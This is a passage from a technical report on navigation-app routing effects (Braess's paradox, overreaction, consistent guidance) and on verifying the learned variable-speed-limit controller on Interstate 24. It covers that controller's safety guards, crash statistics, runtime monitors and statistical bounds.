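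Braess's original example had six cars, whose travel time rose from 83 to 92 when the extra road opened. Bittihn and Schadschneider also review laboratory experiments in which people chose routes repeatedly for real money. The participants settled into the user equilibrium both with and without the extra road, and their travel times rose when it opened. Real drivers are less consistent, and in one study that tracked cars by GPS, only about a third took the fastest route. Routing apps should bring traffic closer to the user equilibrium, which helps drivers only if travel times at that equilibrium are good.

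### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the user equilibrium divided by the total in the system optimum. In the bridge example it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it can't exceed 4/3 in any network if every road's travel time is linear, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the flow.

Two roads are enough to reach that limit. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes.

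Real travel times rise much more steeply near capacity. Planners often use a formula in which delay grows with the fourth power of the flow. If the second road takes x⁴ hours instead of x, the price of anarchy is 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power increases. The theorem also assumes that each flow has a single travel time, but on the fundamental diagram the same flow can occur at two very different speeds. A certifier therefore can't assume that selfish routing adds at most a third to travel times.

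### When information hurts the people who receive it

In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study what happens when some drivers learn about more roads but the road network stays the same. In their model, each type of driver knows a certain set of roads and takes the quickest route within it. The paradox occurs when learning about extra roads increases a group's own travel time.

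The bridge example shows how this can happen. Suppose the free link has always existed, but only app users know about it:

| App users | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The first few hundred app users gain a lot and delay other drivers only a little. Beyond 2,500 users, even those with the app are worse off than before anyone had it. But at every level of adoption, app users have a shorter trip than other drivers, so each remaining driver still has a reason to install the app.

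For networks with one origin, one destination and two-way roads, Acemoglu and colleagues prove exactly in which networks the paradox can't occur. Such a network is linearly independent if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. The paradox can't occur in a linearly independent network, or in a series of them joined end to end. In any other network of this kind, it occurs for some travel-time functions.

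Three parallel roads between two towns are safe, and so are two parallel roads followed by another two. Adding a single bypass around all four removes the protection. Drivers who don't take the bypass can combine either road in the first pair with either road in the second, so none of their routes includes a road that no other route uses.

A computer can check for this property in time proportional to the size of the network. Few real networks have it, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. In a network that lacks the property, some travel times would produce the paradox. To find out whether a particular city's do, an engineer has to compute the equilibrium with measured travel times.

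### Forecasts that fail because drivers follow them

Route choices may never settle into an equilibrium. If an app reports that a road is clear and thousands of drivers turn onto it, the report becomes false. Researchers call this overreaction, and Bittihn and Schadschneider cite evidence of it in road networks with routing apps.

Old data make it worse. Suppose that 600 drivers set out every ten minutes and choose between two similar routes. If n of them take a route, it takes them 10 + n/30 minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 20-minute trip. The app displays the previous group's travel times. Four drivers in five take the route that the app shows as quicker, and the rest split evenly:

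| Group | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Time on A (minutes) | Time on B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 270 | 21 | 19 |
| 2 | 60 | 540 | 12 | 28 |
| 3 | 540 | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| 4 | 60 | 540 | 12 | 28 |

The swings continue indefinitely. From the third group on, drivers who follow the app expect a 12-minute trip and get a 28-minute one. The average trip takes 26.4 minutes, compared with 20 if drivers had no information and split evenly.

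A milder response can prevent this. Suppose each minute of difference in the displayed times moves g drivers away from an even split. An imbalance of d drivers on one route then becomes one of gd/15 on the other in the next group. If g is 10, an initial imbalance of 30 drivers shrinks to 20 and then 13. If g is 20, it grows to 40 and then 53. Since g depends on how many people use the app, doubling the number of users can turn a stable pair of routes into an unstable one.

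Drivers who rely on their own memory react more slowly than app users, because one bad trip barely changes an average over many. In *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) report simulations of Braess's network in which such drivers settled into the user equilibrium. When everyone used app-style estimates based on the current positions of all cars, traffic still settled if density was low, but at higher densities it swung around the equilibrium. The simulated cars hop from cell to cell when the next cell is empty, so the densities at which traffic swung don't carry over to real roads.

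### Stability and slower reactions

Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, analyse these swings without assuming any delay in the data. In their model, drivers receive current travel times and can change route at every junction. For two parallel highways that are both congested, the equations are

$$\dot{x}_1 = r\lambda - C, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = (1-r)\lambda - C, \qquad \dot{r} = r(1-r)(x_2 - x_1)$$

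Here x₁ and x₂ are the densities on the highways, λ is the inflow, C is the capacity of each highway and r is the share of drivers who choose the first one. Travel time is proportional to density, so drivers move towards the emptier highway.

Suppose the first highway is fuller. Drivers start to avoid it, and eventually the two densities are equal. By then most drivers are choosing the second highway, which keeps filling until enough of them switch back. The quantity

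$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 - x_1)^2 - \lambda \ln\big[r(1-r)\big]$$

never changes, much like the energy of a pendulum without friction, so the swings neither grow nor fade. (The paper prints one sign in this formula differently, but its own derivation leads to the version here.) In free-flowing traffic the swings do fade, because a fuller highway then also empties faster.

The swings between the two highways can't last forever if the inflow is below their combined capacity, because the queues shrink until at least one highway flows freely. They could still last for much of a rush hour. Bianchin and Pasqualetti found repeating swings in a simulated network of seven roads, even though the roads had no capacity limit.

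For general networks, Bianchin and Pasqualetti use passivity, a concept from control theory. A system is passive if its stored energy, in a generalised sense, never rises by more than the energy supplied from outside. Connecting two passive systems in a feedback loop can't create energy, so small disturbances stay small. They argue that traffic and route choice are both passive. An equilibrium is therefore marginally stable, meaning that traffic starting near it stays near it but may never reach it.

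Their remedy is to control how fast drivers react, which an app could do by changing how often it updates its recommendations. They multiply the rate at which drivers switch routes by a factor that depends on congestion. In their example, the factor is zero while the travel times ahead are at or below their equilibrium values, and it rises as travel times exceed those values. Small differences in a lightly loaded network then cause no switching. In the seven-road simulation, the swings died out.

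The proof has gaps that matter for a guarantee. It covers a network with no inflow, and the claim that inflow only shifts the equilibrium doesn't automatically hold when outflow levels off at capacity. The remedy also requires outflow to increase with travel time, but in a queue discharging at capacity, travel time rises while outflow stays the same. The app needs the equilibrium travel times, which change with demand and weather. The model leaves out spillback from one road to another.

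Bianchin and Pasqualetti compare their model with detector data from two parallel California freeways, State Route 60 and Interstate 10, on Friday 6 March 2020. The measured densities rise and fall roughly as the model predicts. This is weak evidence for the model's mechanism, because the data cover one day and don't show which route each driver chose. Ordinary changes in demand could produce a similar pattern.

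### Consistent guidance

An app could instead allow for its own influence and publish a forecast that remains true after drivers have acted on it. Engineers call this consistent guidance. If τ is the list of forecast travel times, r(τ) the route choices it leads to and T(r) the travel times that result, the forecast is consistent when

$$\tau = T\big(r(\tau)\big)$$

A travel-time forecast that remains accurate after drivers respond to it is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if travel times stay within a finite range and small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the resulting travel times.

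Abrupt responses can violate the second condition. In the example with 600 drivers, every possible forecast is wrong if route B is made two minutes longer, four in five drivers still follow the app, and drivers split evenly when it shows a tie. If the app shows A as quicker, A takes 28 minutes and B takes 14. If it shows B as quicker, B takes 30 and A takes 12. If it shows a tie, A takes 20 and B takes 22.

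If drivers respond gradually, a consistent forecast exists. If each minute of difference moves 20 drivers, the app can forecast 20.6 minutes for A and 21.4 for B. About 17 extra drivers then choose A, and both times come true. The same response made traffic swing ever more widely when the app displayed old data, so drivers won't necessarily find the consistent forecast by trial and error. The app has to calculate it in advance, for example by simulating the response to a draft forecast, averaging the result with the draft and repeating until the numbers stop changing.

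The calculation's accuracy depends on the app's model of its users. If each minute of difference moves 20 drivers but the app assumes 10, it will forecast a difference of 1.2 minutes when the real difference will be 0.4. A second company's app adds another unknown because it has its own users and forecasts.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti show that an equilibrium exists only if the inflow is below the capacity of the narrowest set of roads that all the traffic must cross. Above that, queues keep growing, so a constant forecast cannot stay true, though one that rises over time might. Near capacity, one extra vehicle can also trigger a breakdown that reduces a bottleneck's outflow by 10%. Because breakdowns are random, a forecast near capacity would have to be a range or a probability to reflect the uncertainty.

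### A stable pattern with a growing queue

Even accurate forecasts and stable route choices don't guarantee that traffic gets through. In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) model an access road that splits into a short route carrying up to 900 vehicles an hour and a longer one carrying up to 1,800. Unlike Bianchin and Pasqualetti, they limit how many vehicles each route can accept. They prove that traffic on the two routes always settles into a single equilibrium.

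When 2,100 vehicles an hour arrive, the two routes can together carry them all. Without an app, a third of the drivers take the short route, which is within its capacity. Once about 15% of drivers use the app and follow it closely, more choose the short route than it can carry. By the paper's formulas, at high adoption almost 390 vehicles an hour are left queuing on the access road, even though the longer route has room for nearly 1,000 more. Drivers still choose the short route because the travel times they compare don't include the wait to enter it.

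With only 1,500 vehicles an hour, no such queue forms, and average travel time is lowest when 27.5% of drivers use the app. As in the bridge example, a moderate number of informed drivers is better than none or all.

Toso and colleagues repeated the case with 2,100 vehicles in Aimsun, a commercial simulator that models each vehicle individually. At high adoption the short route again filled up and the access road became denser, though the queue levelled off instead of growing indefinitely. Total travel time on the two routes fell because fewer vehicles were getting onto them, so under a specification that covered only those routes, the failure would count as an improvement.

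### What simulations of real cities show

The largest comparison of commercial apps, *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), simulates the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. It estimates trips from GPS records of private cars and uses routes requested for those trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. The share of drivers who follow an app rises from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, with ten runs in the traffic simulator SUMO at each step. The other drivers take a randomly altered version of the fastest route, to represent imperfect knowledge.

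At full adoption, the number of road segments with any traffic fell by 12% to 14% in Florence, 4% to 7% in Milan and 10% to 14% in Rome, depending on the app. Motorways and major arterial roads make up about 6% of the network, but their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

In heavy traffic in Milan, the Google and TomTom services cut total emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption. In Rome, emissions fell at low adoption, but for four of the six services they ended up 0.5% to 9.1% above the starting level. TomTom's eco-routing takes fuel consumption into account but followed the same general pattern as the others, so a route that saves fuel for one car may not save any when thousands of cars take it.

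These results leave out the feedback between apps and traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the apps relied on typical traffic and couldn't respond to queues that their own users caused in the simulation. The researchers think this feedback would concentrate traffic further, but it could also reduce the concentration, because an app with live data would send some drivers away from a road that had filled up.

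A simulation by Alexandre Bayen's group at Berkeley and its collaborators suggests the opposite. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues, 2017) models Interstate 210 at Pasadena, California, and two parallel arterial roads, with a demand of 27,500 vehicles an hour. Without apps, most drivers stayed on the congested freeway even though the arterials were faster. As app use increased, more traffic moved to the arterials, until travel times on all three roads were equal at about 17% adoption. Arterials have traffic lights and stop signs, so they handle the extra traffic less efficiently than a freeway.

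The disagreement may come mostly from what each simulation assumes about drivers without an app. The simulated drivers in the Italian cities wander onto minor roads, so an app brings them back to the main ones, while those in Pasadena stay on the freeway, so an app takes them off it. These are assumptions rather than measurements, so a certifier would need local data on how people drive without advice.

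Diverting traffic doesn't always harm residents. *Who Breathes the Detour?*, a 2026 simulation study, rerouted traffic in the Swiss village of Schattdorf and found lower nitrogen dioxide around homes. Rerouting 5% of vehicles every six minutes reduced it as much as rerouting 10% or 15%. The result comes from a single simulation run in a village with several parallel roads.

### Evidence from real roads

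Complaints about traffic on side streets are common, but they are not controlled measurements. The best-known case is Leonia, a small New Jersey town beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge. In January 2018, it closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour. Officials blamed navigation apps for sending commuters through the town. A court struck down the original restrictions later that year.

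A more dangerous case arose during the Los Angeles fires of December 2017. According to news reports, police asked drivers not to rely on navigation apps because some were directing people into neighbourhoods near the flames. Streets there were empty because residents had left, and an algorithm that favours light traffic can send drivers down evacuated streets. It is unclear from the reports how many drivers followed such directions.

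App operators have much better data. Google Research has suggested that digital platforms could help coordinate road traffic across a whole network, as aviation does with airspace. Google has tested a limited form of this on real drivers in ten US cities, including Los Angeles, New York and Chicago. It changed Google Maps to prefer alternative routes with similar travel times, so that fewer trips used selected congested road segments. For six months it alternated daily between the new algorithm and the ordinary one. Speeds on the selected segments rose by a median of about 2%, which corresponds to a 0.5% to 1% fall in the rate of fuel consumption.

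This is stronger evidence than any of the simulations, because both algorithms ran on the same roads with the same population of drivers. It also shows that an app can reduce congestion without sending people on much longer trips. But the figures cover only the segments Google chose to relieve, not the roads that took the diverted traffic. Daily switching also can't reveal slow changes, such as commuters leaving home at a different time once a road improves.

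Other figures from the company are estimates. Google reports that 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025. ESG News' *Google Expands AI Mobility Tools Across Brazil, Cutting Fuel Use and Emissions* gives the estimated saving as 2.1 million litres of fuel, or less than 50 millilitres per person for the month. In an earlier Google simulation of Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, the company's routing cut travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide by 1.7%.

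Apps are probably most useful when something unexpected happens. Suppose that in the earlier crash example, an app diverts 1,000 of the 4,500 vehicles an hour until the crew clears the road. The backlog then reaches 250 vehicles instead of 750 and clears in ten minutes, and the delay falls from 375 to about 83 vehicle-hours. If the detour adds five minutes to each of the 500 diverted drivers' trips, the total delay is still only a third of what it was. This works only if the other road has room for the diverted vehicles and the app doesn't send everybody there at once.

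### Turn ratios as the output of an algorithm

The box method for building signal controllers assumes fixed turn ratios. When drivers use a routing app, those ratios depend on traffic across the network and on a company's software, which can invalidate a proof even if every road behaves exactly as modeled.

In the earlier three-link example, link 1 releases up to 20 vehicles in a step, half of them enter link 2, and link 2 then holds at most 43. Suppose an app sends 80% of the traffic to link 2 when link 3 reaches 40 vehicles. Then up to 16 vehicles enter link 2 in a step instead of 10, and its count can reach 49, just below its capacity of 50.

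The error also undermines the proof, which relies on the rule that more vehicles on one exit never increase the next count on the other. An app reverses that effect when it diverts drivers from the full exit to the emptier one. Blocking and diversion can both happen at the same junction, so the effect can go in either direction, and checking two corners of a box may miss the worst case.

A verifier could let the turn ratio take any value, as the method of verified parts does, but a limit on app use gives a narrower range. In the model that Toso and colleagues use, a fraction α of drivers follow the app and the rest keep to fixed habits. If a share β₀ of those other drivers choose a given exit, the turn ratio must satisfy

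$$(1-\alpha)\beta_0 \;\le\; \beta \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\beta_0 + \alpha$$

whatever the algorithm recommends. With an even split by habit and 40% of drivers following apps, the ratio lies between 30% and 70%. At most 14 vehicles then enter link 2, and its upper limit is 47. The proof is valid again, with less room to spare, as long as the verifier checks the extreme ratios as well as the extreme queues.

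That range depends on how many drivers follow apps, which the road authority may not know and the companies' own models may not be enough to determine. Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* describes "congestion functions", which relate speed to vehicle volume much as a fundamental diagram does but use data from only some of the vehicles. If the number of drivers who share their location doubles, the same volume in the data represents half as much traffic, so the curve needs correcting even though the road hasn't changed.

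Signals and apps can also react to each other. Suppose a signal gives more green time to the approach with the longest queue. That route becomes quicker, the app recommends it to more drivers, and the queue grows again. The max-pressure theorem, which assumes fixed average turn ratios, doesn't cover this loop. A proof for the combined system would need a model of the app, or at least a limit on how far and how fast it can change the ratios.

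In a ten-city experiment, Google altered its route recommendations from one day to the next for six months. A signal controller certified with Monday's turn ratios could have faced different ones on Tuesday, even with no change in roads, signals or demand.

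## Guarantees for a controller in service

A learned controller has been setting speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville since 8 March 2024. Fixed rules restrict what the signs can display, and researchers measure how traffic moves, but nobody has proved that the controller prevents queues or crashes.

### How the I-24 system sets a limit

The system has 67 controllers, one for each sign gantry, covering both directions of a 17-mile (27 km) stretch. They all run the same neural network. Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It uses the speed and occupancy from its own radar sensor and from the next controller upstream, plus the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. The controllers therefore set their limits in order, starting from the downstream end.

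Zhang and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns to favour those that score well. The scoring penalised high speed limits in congestion, and rewarded a gradual slowdown before a queue and high limits on a clear road. The training road was seven miles long, with eight controllers and a single merge that caused all the congestion. The researchers set only 5% of the simulated drivers to obey the signs, because they expected low compliance. The share who in effect complied was higher, because a driver who obeys also holds up the cars behind.

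### The action mask and the safety guards

It is hard to prove much about a neural network, but easy to restrict its output. The I-24 software first applies an action mask, which removes forbidden choices before the network picks one. American rules allow a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs that warn of slowing traffic, so the mask requires

$$a_i \le a_{i-1} + 10$$

where a_i is the limit at one gantry and a_{i−1} is the limit at the next one downstream. If the downstream sign shows 30, only 30 and 40 remain. The gantries are about half a mile apart, so drivers approaching a queue at full speed see 60, 50, 40 and 30 over a mile and a half.

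A speed-matching guard then corrects some limits that are far from the actual traffic speed, which the traffic centre considers hard to explain to drivers. If the network outputs 30 mph, or outputs 70 mph when occupancy is high, the guard substitutes the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, capped at 10 mph above the next sign downstream. With traffic at 43 mph and the next sign at 60, the limit becomes 50 in either case. The guard does not change outputs of 40, 50 or 60, so a limit of 60 can stay up over a queue moving at 20 mph.

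Another guard caps each limit at the legal maximum for that stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places. The last guard removes a "bounce", where a single sign shows a higher limit than the signs on both sides. It lowers the middle sign to the higher of its two neighbours, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

An earlier description of the system, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses the lower neighbour instead. If the guard checks three signs at a time, that version changes 30, 60, 50, 40 to 30, 30, 50, 40, which has a new bounce at 50. The later version gives 30, 50, 50, 40, which has no bounce. Even a one-line guard can therefore be wrong, but a computer can find such mistakes by trying all 625 combinations of limits on four neighbouring signs.

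If the software works as described, the guards enforce their rules whatever the network does, and proving this requires no traffic model. The traffic centre's own software also checks the limits before posting them. However, the 10 mph rule applies to all the signs at one moment, while a driver passes them one after another. At 60 mph, half a mile takes 30 seconds, and the limits can change in that time. A driver who passes a 70 mph sign may find a 40 mph sign at the next gantry, because none of these rules restricts how much a sign can change between updates.

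### How often the guards intervene

The system made 34,032,683 decisions in its first six months. The share that reached the signs unaltered depends on which gantries and hours are included:

| Gantries | All day | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Eastbound, all | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Westbound, 70 mph maximum only | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, 70 mph maximum only | 97.6% | 86.5% |

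The widely quoted 98% excludes gantries with lower maximum limits, where the cap overrides the network whenever it outputs 70 on a clear road. It also includes quiet hours, when the correct limit is nearly always 70. The peak-hour figures are more informative because the limits matter most then.

CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, an announcement from a research network, reports 70 million decisions after a year and calls the 98% "effectiveness". That figure is only the share of decisions that needed no correction after the mask had removed the forbidden choices, so a sign showing 70 mph over a hidden queue could still count as a success.

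### The simulator and the road

In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the simulator's traffic differed from real traffic. They took ten samples of 1,000 controller inputs from simulations and ten from real westbound peak hours on different days. They compared the samples using the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the values in one sample would have to move to match another. The simulated samples were close together and the real ones varied from day to day, but the distance between simulated and real samples was larger than the distances within either group.

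The researchers consider the network robust to this mismatch because the guards seldom had to correct its output. That is weak evidence, since a speed limit can satisfy every guard and still be wrong for the traffic. The distance also compares only the inputs, so it doesn't measure whether real drivers respond to a sign as simulated drivers do.

A simulated fall in crashes is a poor basis for a guarantee, because simulations can reproduce traffic inaccurately. AutoTune's simulations of the same road lost their stop-and-go waves. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites errors that often exceed 60% in methods that try to reproduce both individual vehicles and the overall flow. It also cites a study in which a 20% error in reproducing how vehicles interact could distort a safety evaluation by up to 135%.

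### Correct warnings

A more useful measure is whether the signs warned drivers who then met slow traffic. Zhang and colleagues used the I-24 cameras to reconstruct the speeds drivers would have met on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. A driver needed a warning if traffic fell below 30 mph before the next gantry, and the warning was correct if the last sign the driver passed showed 30. The learned controller gave a correct warning in 88.6% of the cases that needed one, compared with 74.4% for the rule-based algorithm it replaced. When a sign did show 30, the warning was false only 1.6% of the time.

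The rule-based algorithm ran in the background during this test, so the two methods were compared on the same traffic. The improvement is convincing, but about one warning in nine was still missing.

The success rate also depended on the data used to check it, and appeared to be 98.0% when the researchers used the radar data that the controller receives. These data are averaged over 90 seconds and all lanes, which hides short slowdowns from both the controller and anyone who uses them to check it. With camera data as input, the controller would have given 94.0% of the warnings, so part of the problem is the measurement rather than the learned policy.

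### Crashes and delay

The most quoted safety result is a 26% fall in the crash rate. It comes from comparing the year after the signs went live, on 20 June 2023, with the year before. Zhang and colleagues split the crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit, or would have been if the system had existed:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
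| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Maximum limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. This treats crashes under maximum limits as a control group, but the algorithm determines which group each crash belongs to. If the reconstruction of the earlier year reduced limits slightly more readily than the live system did, crashes would move from the first row to the second without any change in safety. The fall from about 221 to 190 crashes a year under reduced limits is only one and a half times the typical random variation in such a difference. The learned controller also ran for only the last three and a half months of that year.

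*ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), the Tennessee Department of Transportation's own evaluation, reports the 14% instead. It also gives separate results for March to December 2024, when the learned controller was in use. Crashes were 16% lower than in the same months of 2021 and 2022, and rear-end crashes were 23% lower. Neither had changed much under the earlier rules. But serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30, and the periods under the earlier rules and the learned controller cover different seasons.

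The crash records are incomplete too. Over about five months, 36% of all the crashes on I-24 appeared only on camera and not in official databases. A modest change in reporting could therefore look like a change in safety.

The strongest comparison is in Gu and Han's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2025), which used three nearby motorway sections without the system to predict how many crashes I-24 would otherwise have had. The model predicted 1,314 rear-end crashes and 1,130 occurred, a reduction of 14.0%. A similar system on Interstate 95 in Virginia cut the rear-end crash rate by 9% (U.S. Department of Transportation, *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95*, 2026), so some reduction on I-24 is plausible. However, Gu and Han's figure covers both algorithms and the lane-control signs installed with them, so it doesn't isolate the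 learned controller's effect.

Their results for serious injuries are less reliable. They report an 18.1% reduction, but their table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.3, which would be a 16% increase. A count of 24 would give the stated reduction. By their count, secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier crash, fell from 97 to 78 in the system's first year, a 20% drop. Zhang and colleagues report a 50% drop over almost the same period.

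Gu and Han found that peak delay per mile rose by about 10% eastbound and 41% westbound, partly because traffic grew. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates from a model that the best possible speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay on 5.6 km of the road over eight congested days. The live system can't use such limits freely, because speed matching keeps its limits close to the current traffic speed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more ambitious ways of dissolving waves, such as slowing traffic well upstream as SPECIALIST does.

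### Proving a result for a set of models

A guarantee about queues is safer if the verifier proves it for a set of models instead of only the one that fits best.

In the earlier crash example, the queue cleared in 30 minutes at a demand of 4,500 vehicles an hour and an outflow of 6,000. If demand can be anywhere from 4,300 to 4,700 and the outflow from 5,400 to 6,000, the queue takes between 23 and 73 minutes to clear. A 75-minute deadline is then provable, but a one-hour deadline isn't, even though the best-fitting model predicts 30 minutes.

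For speed limits, the set must also cover different rates of compliance. Gu and Han found almost perfect compliance in the slow lane and much lower, more variable compliance in the fast lane, especially among drivers heading into Nashville. They inferred this from average speeds, so they couldn't tell a driver who obeyed the sign from one stuck behind a slower car. A cautious range would therefore run from the 5% compliance assumed in training to nearly full compliance.

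Widening the parameter ranges of one model isn't always enough. If the specification concerns stop-and-go waves, the set of models has to include one that can generate them, which the kinematic wave model can't do.

Recalibration can keep the set smaller. *On the Input Sensitivity of METANET Models* (2026) derives limits on how much errors in the input data can affect METANET, a widely used second-order traffic model. On an hour of I-24 data containing stop-and-go waves, the limits were tighter when the model's parameters could change during the hour than when they were fixed. But a verifier has to cover the next hour, for which no parameters have been fitted yet, so it would need a further assumption about how quickly they can change.

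### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks a proof's assumptions while the system operates and switches to a fallback controller if any assumption fails. A monitor that checks only for the forbidden event usually reacts too late. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stay at least a foot from other cars. Once the gap is down to a foot, a collision may be unavoidable, so the monitor has to check the stopping distance instead. The same applies to queues, as the crash example showed.

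Their method derives the monitor from the safety proof. The monitor compares each measurement with the previous one and checks whether the model allows the change. They prove that the system is safe as long as these checks pass, even with bounded errors in the sensors and in how the controller's commands take effect. When the controller sets speed limits, drivers who ignore the signs cause the second kind of error.

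The fallback is much more dependable against a bad command than against a bad model, because the software can replace a bad command before it takes effect, as the I-24 guards do. An error in the model shows only once traffic deviates from the model's predictions. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had taken over when the deviation began, but the queue has already grown by the time detectors reveal the deviation.

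Detector errors also limit what can be concluded when a monitor raises no alarm. Suppose a proof assumes that at least 5,400 vehicles an hour leave a queue, or 450 in five minutes. If the detector misses up to 4% of vehicles, a true count of 450 can appear as 432, so an alarm threshold of 450 would cause false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 432 avoids them, but the absence of an alarm then guarantees an outflow of only 5,184 vehicles an hour. In the crash example, this lengthens the guaranteed clearance time from 50 to 66 minutes.

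In the worst case calculated earlier, where a crash blocks every lane, the tail of the queue moves back at 14.3 km/h and covers 1.2 km during the five-minute wait. The specification must allow for at least that much spare road, plus room for the fallback to take effect.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms on a large system. The I-24 controllers make about 193,000 decisions a day, so a check that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions would trigger about 19 unnecessary switches daily. Frequent switching can disturb traffic. Castro and Barbour describe an earlier corridor-management system in which traffic swung between routes so severely that engineers had to correct it before they could begin any evaluation.

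The choice of fallback isn't obvious. An automated car can often stop, but a motorway with a queue has no comparable safe state. The old rule-based algorithm could take over the I-24 signs, with the same guards restricting its output. The signs would still follow their rules, but this wouldn't ensure that the queue stops growing.

### The rule of three

Statistics can bound how often a controller fails without explaining why. Let p be the chance that a queue blocks a junction during a weekday peak. If the days are independent and alike, the chance of n days without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

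$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller goes a year without a violation in 250 weekday peaks, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that its daily violation rate is at most 1.2%.

That is a weak guarantee, because a rate of 1.2% would mean an average of three blocked junctions a year and only a 5% chance of none in the following year. A single violation in the 250 days would have raised the bound to 1.9%. Showing that the rate is at most one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 peaks without a violation, or 120 years. Twenty similar motorways could collect the data in six years, but only if they were alike in everything that affects the queues.

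The number of separate tests is closer to the number of traffic peaks than to the number of decisions. Neighbouring controllers respond to much the same traffic, successive decisions are only 30 seconds apart, and one blocked junction can affect thousands of decisions. Applying the rule to 34 million decisions without a violation, instead of to the number of days, would give a rate below one in 11 million, but that figure would wrongly treat each decision as a separate test.

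### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a forecast an error margin based on its past errors. It works with any forecasting method, from a triangular diagram to a neural network, and needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

An engineer could forecast the longest queue on each of 99 past peaks, using a model fitted to other days, and record how far the real queue exceeded each forecast. Adding the 95th smallest of these errors to the next forecast gives an upper limit for the next queue. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 km and the forecast is 4.2 km, the limit is 5 km. If the new day is statistically interchangeable with the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked, so the queue stays within the limit with a probability of at least 95%.

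Using the longest queue of the whole peak matters because a 95% margin for each five-minute interval would have many chances to fail in the same morning.

Rare failures still require a lot of data. A margin that fails at most once in 1,000 peaks needs at least 999 past peaks, or four years of weekdays, and a limit of one failure in 10,000 needs 40 years. Those 40 years are fewer than the 120 required by the rule of three because the conformal probability is an average over all the records the engineer might have collected. It does not give 95% confidence in the failure rate for any particular record.

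The guarantee also holds only on average across types of day. Suppose one peak in 20 has a serious crash. A margin that covers 99% of ordinary peaks but only 19% of those with crashes still covers 95% overall. Engineers could calibrate a separate margin for crash days, but collecting data from 99 of those days would take about eight years at that rate.

### When the days stop being alike

Both statistical methods assume that future days will resemble those on record, and I-24 has changed too much for that to be a safe assumption over long periods. Gu and Han counted 123 secondary crashes in the year to June 2019, 308 in the next year and 158 in the year after that, all before the speed-limit signs existed. The pandemic began during the year with 308 crashes, but it can't explain the whole jump, because most of that year came before it. An evaluation that used that year as its baseline would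 have attributed a 75% reduction to the new signs. Castro and Barbour left out data from 2020 for this kind of reason.

The vehicles are changing as well. In the example triangle, if a fifth of drivers switched to automated vehicles that keep a 2-second time gap instead of 1.5 seconds, each lane's capacity would fall by about 5%, from 2,000 to 1,895 vehicles an hour. In the earlier breakdown example, a 5% loss of capacity raises the chance of a breakdown within an hour from 34% to 56% at a flow of 5,400 vehicles an hour. Wider use of string-unstable cruise control could add to the problem.

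A road authority may not see such a change coming. Zhao and Yu point out that it is often impossible to tell whether a passing vehicle has automated driving or is using it, and manufacturers keep their algorithms confidential. A software update could change overnight how thousands of cars follow each other, with no visible change in the fleet.

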